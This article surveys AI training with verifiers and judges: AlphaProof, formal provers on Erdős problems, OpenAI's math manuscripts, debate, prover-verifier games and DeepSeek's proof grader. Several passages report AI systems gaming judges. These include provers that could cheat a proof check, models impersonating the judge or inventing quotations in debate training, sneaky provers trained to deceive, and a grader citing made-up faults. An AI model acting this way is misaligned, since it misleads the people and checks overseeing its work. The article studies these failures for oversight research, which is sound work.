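| What games supply | What Lean supplies | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A correct and fixed rule for success | The kernel's verdict | Yes, for the formal statement |
| An exact simulator | The exact state after any tactic | Yes |
| An opponent of matching strength | Nothing | No |
| A limited set of moves | Any text, with invalid tactics rejected at once | Partly |
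| Positions that can be judged early | A list of the remaining goals, but not their difficulty | Partly |
| No gap between training and use | The same kernel in both | Yes for formal statements, no for questions in ordinary language |

Unlike a test suite, which covers only some inputs, a theorem about all whole numbers covers every one of them. AlphaProof can also return to any earlier state of a proof, which a player can't do in a real match, so it runs one search over the whole proof and never has to commit to a move.

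Defining the moves for a search is less of an obstacle in formal proof than in ordinary text, where a language model almost never writes the same step twice. AlphaProof's network generates several tactics for a state, and the program discards any that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same new state. The search can then return to the same few branches, as in Go. It samples more tactics at states it visits often, in case the first ones didn't include a good one.

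A value network is also better suited to judging Lean states than to judging reasoning in ordinary language, where a model can always correct a mistake. A bad tactic in Lean can replace a provable goal with one that has no proof, and no further tactic on that branch will repair it. AlphaProof's network estimates how many steps remain, and this estimate guides the search.

### Eighty million problems from one million

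Every game of Go starts from an empty board, and the players' moves produce all the other positions. Mathematics has no such starting position, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to prove, and people had formalised very few.

DeepMind trained a Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model practised on problems with known translations, and AlphaProof checked its translations by trying to prove them equivalent to the experts'. In total, the model turned about one million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements, many of them alternative translations of the same problem.

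The model's first translation was correct for 60% of 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. The rate was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. A mistranslated problem can still be used for training because it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and the kernel's reward is still correct for that statement.

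AlphaProof didn't start from random weights. Its network, with 3 billion parameters, first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 examples of tactics from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The training loop then had four steps:

1. A program called the matchmaker picks a statement and decides whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it.
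2. AlphaProof searches for a proof, guided by its network.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. The network trains on the successful proofs and disproofs, learning to predict each tactic and the number of steps that remained.

The matchmaker partly fills the role of a self-play opponent by choosing which statements AlphaProof tries to prove, though it can't create new ones. It favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and lowers the priority of statements that AlphaProof always proves or never solves. After each failure, it gives a statement more search time, up to a limit.

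AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so its network learns nothing from a search that makes progress but doesn't finish. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned from its searches even in games it lost.

The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one day of computation on one of Google's AI chips. Translating the training problems, a step AlphaZero didn't need, took even more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

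### Training on variants of one problem

If AlphaProof can't solve a problem by searching for longer, it can train specifically for that problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the original problem together. The easier variants serve as a curriculum for the hard problem. Hubert and colleagues report these results on problems that experts had translated:

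| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a contest for university students in North America. The method in the last row uses a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search and solves about 15 percentage points more of the problems. Most of the remaining failures on the IMO set are in combinatorics, where AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the problems even with the longest training, compared with 75.7% in number theory. Poor translations may have contributed by leaving AlphaProof with fewer faithful combinatorics problems to practise on.

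### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's settings before the 2024 IMO, then tested it on the new problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

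AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It trained on variants of each problem it solved for two to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians judged the proofs and gave each solution full marks, for a combined score of 28 points out of 42, one point below a gold medal.

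AlphaProof's score probably didn't depend on the human translations. In a side experiment, DeepMind's translation model correctly translated the same three problems that AlphaProof solved. However, the experts' own attempts to translate one of the combinatorics problems failed throughout the first day.

### What the kernel leaves open

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The obvious translation of "subtracting 5 from a number and adding 5 gives the number back" is therefore false for 3. Anyone who translates a problem has to notice such details.

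Contradictory assumptions in a formal statement cause the opposite fault. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a program can prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics. Hubert and colleagues found such statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of formal problems, and corrected them before testing AlphaProof on it.

Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, but "density" has several technical meanings. A formal prover disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. The kernel correctly accepted both proofs, but a person had to decide which result answered the question.

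A prover with broad access to a computer can also cheat without breaking the rules of logic. It could redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, add the conclusion as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use a stricter program, Comparator. It requires the submitted statement and all its definitions to match a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, away from the machine the prover used. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated system it runs in.

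The rules also can't determine which theorems are worth proving. Lean will accept proofs of endless true statements that interest nobody. AlphaProof took its problems from people, and the variants Gemini generated stayed close to a human-written problem. Proposer–solver training can produce more statements, but it too has difficulty producing relevant ones. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that research mathematics also requires developing new concepts, which they call theory building, whereas contest problems use a fixed library of known ones.

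### Formal provers and open problems

Formal provers improved quickly after AlphaProof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam contest, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO by combining Monte Carlo tree search with reasoning in ordinary language. OpenAI also reported a gold-medal score that year, from a model that used no formal tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

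Contest problems have known solutions. Unsolved problems are a harder test, and formal proof has a clear advantage for them because a checker needs no answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, AI systems have to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Most come from Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for posing problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. He had criticised earlier claims based on his website because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods.

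Fifty of the formal statements came from an existing library, and Bloom checked the 18 that an AI system had written. Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It could use Lean throughout to test drafts and correct errors before submitting a proof.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then ran more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, which brought the total solved to five at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved two of the five in every attempt, and two others in only one attempt out of three. Of the 63 unsolved conjectures, 56 had at least two completed attempts each, all of which failed.

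One of the five, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2 and 4, in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. This solution doesn't count towards the benchmark score because it cost $405.

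These results are good evidence that an AI system can solve some important open problems without human guidance. The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument needs standard results that Mathlib lacks. But Adamczewski and Bloom stress that the benchmark measures solving problems and not finding them, which is often the harder part of research.

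By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's manuscripts and their verification

That release, on 6 October 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unnamed model that OpenAI had not made public. They cover 372 groups of related results in many areas of mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Because OpenAI chose what to publish, the ratio of groups to problems, about 9%, isn't a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

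Verification is incomplete. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, repair proofs or clarify conditions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, a figure Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave on 29 November. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean version.

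A Lean proof may not verify the paper that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and released a written proof with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean version sets stronger conditions in places, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians can trust the theorem more than the written proof they are using to understand it.

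OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, with very different levels of checking. One would disprove the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI released the proof with a Lean version and that three specialists, two of whom helped develop the hypothesis, agreed to examine it. The second result, about waves, would also settle the Kakeya conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, and OpenAI released the text of the proof. It withheld the third proof, 1,147 pages on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, while five physicists decide what to do with it.

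It is also unclear who chose some of the questions in the October manuscripts. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions, because these were so specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it, but if the mathematicians are right, the model came up with some of its own problems, whereas AlphaProof had to get such problems from people.

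OpenAI has described its method only in outline. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results in the manuscripts followed one fixed procedure and used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes work used a large swarm of agents. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and its outline doesn't specify whether it trained the model against a proof checker or whether the model used a tree search like AlphaProof's. A Lean proof published with a result doesn't settle either question, because a model can find an argument in ordinary language and translate it into Lean afterwards. The manuscripts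 therefore can't be counted as a success for AlphaZero's method or as evidence that mathematics no longer needs it.

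## Training against a judge where no rule decides the winner

Lean can check a proof only after someone has stated the theorem formally. No formal rule can settle whether an essay, a business plan or a proof in ordinary language is good. Some researchers have kept the structure of a self-play system but replaced the win condition with a judgement. Two early proposals came from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

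### Amplification

Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, saw AlphaGo Zero's loop of search and imitation as a possible model for alignment. In his version, described in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), a question-answering model replaces the network, and a slow procedure he calls capability amplification replaces the search. The procedure calls the model many times, for example to split a question into parts and answer each one. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step, and the next round starts from the improved model.

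Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. Amplification needs only a way to improve the model, but it assumes that the improvement preserves alignment. A model that is trying to do what people want must still be trying to do so after it has thought for longer. Christiano expected tree search aimed at a simple real-world goal to fail this condition, but thought longer thinking might meet it.

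*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method that uses solutions to easier subproblems as the training signal for harder problems. OpenAI explains that amplification has to build up this signal, whereas expert iteration reinforces one that already exists.

Errors can also build up. Suppose every question splits into ten smaller ones, and an answer is right only if all ten smaller answers are right. A model that gets 99% of the smallest questions right gets about 90% right at the next level. After training on those answers, it gets about 37% right at the level above. AlphaGo Zero corrects its errors against the results of finished games. When a reader raised this difference, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable.

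### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a judge while keeping the opponent from self-play. In this zero-sum game, two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the copy that said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the judge. A novice can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good, but can watch two strong copies finish the game and then count the score. A debate similarly follows one line of argument, which the opponents choose by looking for each other's weakest points.

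One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 95 up to 500 and 75 above that. The second number should be 73, so Bob challenges it and Alice has to split that range too. After about ten splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For numbers up to a trillion, 40 splits are enough.

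In theory, ideal debaters can use this kind of narrowing to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a Go game of limited length. A judge who checks one answer without a debate can settle only problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check given the right evidence. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real models don't debate perfectly.

The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Debate is a two-player zero-sum game, so self-play has a definite target, which is the strategy that best persuades the particular judge. That strategy is honest only if the claim holds. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that for questions with a suitable debate protocol, the side arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher pay-off even with limited computation. This result does not establish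 whether the questions people ask have such protocols.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. An honest player and a liar then each named a digit and revealed three pixels chosen by Monte Carlo tree search. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could pick the best of nine false digits. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won on 74.4%. Neither player could falsify a pixel, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

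### Judge accuracy in language-model debates

Experiments with language models usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters by self-play also made judges more accurate.

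Hidden text makes debate look more useful than it may be elsewhere. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves, so some of it comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking. In their own experiment, the judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's answer. A critic, which was another copy of the stronger model, could agree or disagree with the answer. They measured how well the judge recognised right and wrong answers, giving both equal weight:

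| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance, and a simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable gain.

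Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might simply believe what they wanted to hear. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and unfamiliar scientific topics. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy at choosing the true one of two statements from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

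The improvement is real, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a reward signal with that many errors would be weak. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant. When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

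Debate may be most useful as protection against a confident adviser who is wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested model judges on claims about Covid and the climate, and found that a consultant arguing for the right answer helped them a great deal. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced their accuracy, whereas debate was more robust.

### Training against a frozen judge

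Training is a harder test of a judge, because the model being trained can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as the judge. They used an answer key only to measure the results.

One model played two roles. As Alice, it wrote a solution, and as Bob, it criticised the solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers compared this with training Alice alone, against either the judge or the answer key:

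| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. It made more difference later in training, when accuracy without a critic fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

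The critic didn't become honest, though. The researchers had told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he earned reward only when the judge rejected Alice, and by late training he rarely confirmed anything. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

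When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. Matches between earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob suggest that both had stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result. Kenton and colleagues report that solutions also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They suspect that the problems were too easy, which had led Wells and colleagues to restrict their model's reasoning artificially. Neither experiment covers a task without a right answer, where a judge may be worse at telling a sound argument from one that is only persuasive.

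### Helpful and sneaky provers

Developers can also train the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, played either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earned reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from all the provers so far. The prover then trained against the new verifier.

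The goal of the training is completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a sneaky prover of the same kind can produce. Neural networks meet these conditions only approximately, but the verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds.

The effects also appeared in people who had little time to check each solution. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. So a small model can partly stand in for a human reader, but the method also trains a model to deceive people.

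Training for easier checking reduced accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that Kirchner and colleagues' prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee split the job between a solver and a translator, which rewrites the solver's work so that a verifier can check it. The solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, so rewriting barely reduced accuracy. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

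Both methods still need a rule, because the verifier learns from solutions labeled using known answers. But the trained verifier may also work on problems where no answer is available.

### DeepSeek's proof grader

A proof in ordinary language has no final number to check against an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0.

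The grader lists a proof's faults and then gives a score. Its first reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own score and s is the mathematician's. But if the mathematician had given a proof 0, the grader could earn the full reward by giving it 0 too, even if the faults it listed weren't real.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second check. Mathematicians rated the grader's analyses on whether the faults they listed were real and justified the score, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings. The researchers multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported by invented faults earned little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But those quality ratings came from the same meta-verifier that was used in the reward, so they aren't an independent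 measurement.

The grader then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also has to grade its own work, because it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the grader easily found faults. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The highest possible rewards are:

| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
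|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault therefore always pays better than hiding it, and repairing it pays better still.

As the proofs improve, their faults become harder to find, so the grader has to improve too. Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the faults the grader reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults got the lowest score the grader had given it, and one with no confirmed faults got a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced human ones.

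Repeated grading helps with faults that the grader sometimes detects. If the grader detects a fault 10% of the time, the chance that it misses the fault 64 times in a row is about 0.1%. But if it never detects a certain kind of fault, repeating the grading won't help. Copies of KataGo had the same problem when they all misjudged large rings of stones.

For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then judged the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These results are strong evidence that a trained grader can guide a model to correct contest proofs, but they don't show how much of the success came from training with the grader and how much from the heavy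 search afterwards.

### OpenAI's olympiad model and Deep Research

OpenAI's model also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad without Lean. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown attribute this to general methods, including reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks. Wei said progress on such tasks was the early sign that made the team optimistic.

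OpenAI published the proofs, and three former olympiad medallists it had hired all agreed that each one was correct. The model gave no answer to problem six, where earlier models might have written a convincing but wrong proof. There is therefore good evidence for the result, but much less for what caused it. Brown said the team probably couldn't go into much detail about its techniques. The three researchers didn't explain what judged the model's work in training, which we would need to know to compare that judge with a win condition.

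Several other changes could account for part of the success. The model thought for hours instead of seconds, and many agents worked in parallel. Practice on problems with checkable answers may also have carried over to writing proofs. DeepSeek's published method shows that a trained grader could have produced a result like this, but not that OpenAI used one. To measure how much the new training contributed, OpenAI would have to compare models with and without it, giving both the same time to think.

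Brown described Deep Research to Latent Space as an "existence proof" of success without an easy check, but even excellent reports would be similarly hard to interpret. Developers may have found a way to train on reports without a checker, or skills learned on checkable tasks may transfer to reports. Only the first would be an alternative to a verifier.

A program can also check parts of report writing, such as whether a source exists, whether a quoted figure appears in it, or whether a search found a fact that the developer already knew. Access to the web may also explain part of the improvement. In a stronger test, experts would compare reports that the same model wrote before and after training on open-ended work, without knowing which were which, and check the claims in them.

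### Persuading a judge and outgrowing it

The main objection to all these methods is that a player can persuade a judge of something false, or become so strong that the judge no longer understands its work. Neither can happen when the rules of Go decide the winner. The first happened quickly in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, where Alice needed less than a third of the training to learn to impersonate the judge almost every time.

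Irving and colleagues argue that a judge doesn't have to be as strong as the players. The rules of Go stay the same as AlphaZero improves, and a novice can still apply them. But the players must be able to narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check, such as a pixel, a quotation or one prime number. This seems possible in principle for a long proof. It is harder for a forecast that combines many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one piece doesn't settle the question. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, but acknowledge that people are often bad at judging such arguments. If the question is which of two essays is better, even a narrowed disagreement may depend on the judge's taste.

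Another answer is to improve the judge along with the player, as DeepSeek did. That works as long as finding a fault is easier than avoiding it and someone occasionally checks the judge's verdicts against more reliable ones. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels in *DeepSeekMath-V2* agreed well with mathematicians' judgments, but nobody could make that comparison for proofs that no mathematician can follow.

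Developers can also use several judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and a player can exploit all three at once. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighting votes by confidence raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no form of group judgment significantly helped the language models.

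The rules of Go may be the wrong standard for a judge. Outside games, the usual alternative to a judge is an answer key or a test suite, and these also make mistakes, some of which a good judge can avoid. But a judge can become more lenient when a model writes more persuasively, which doesn't happen with an answer key.
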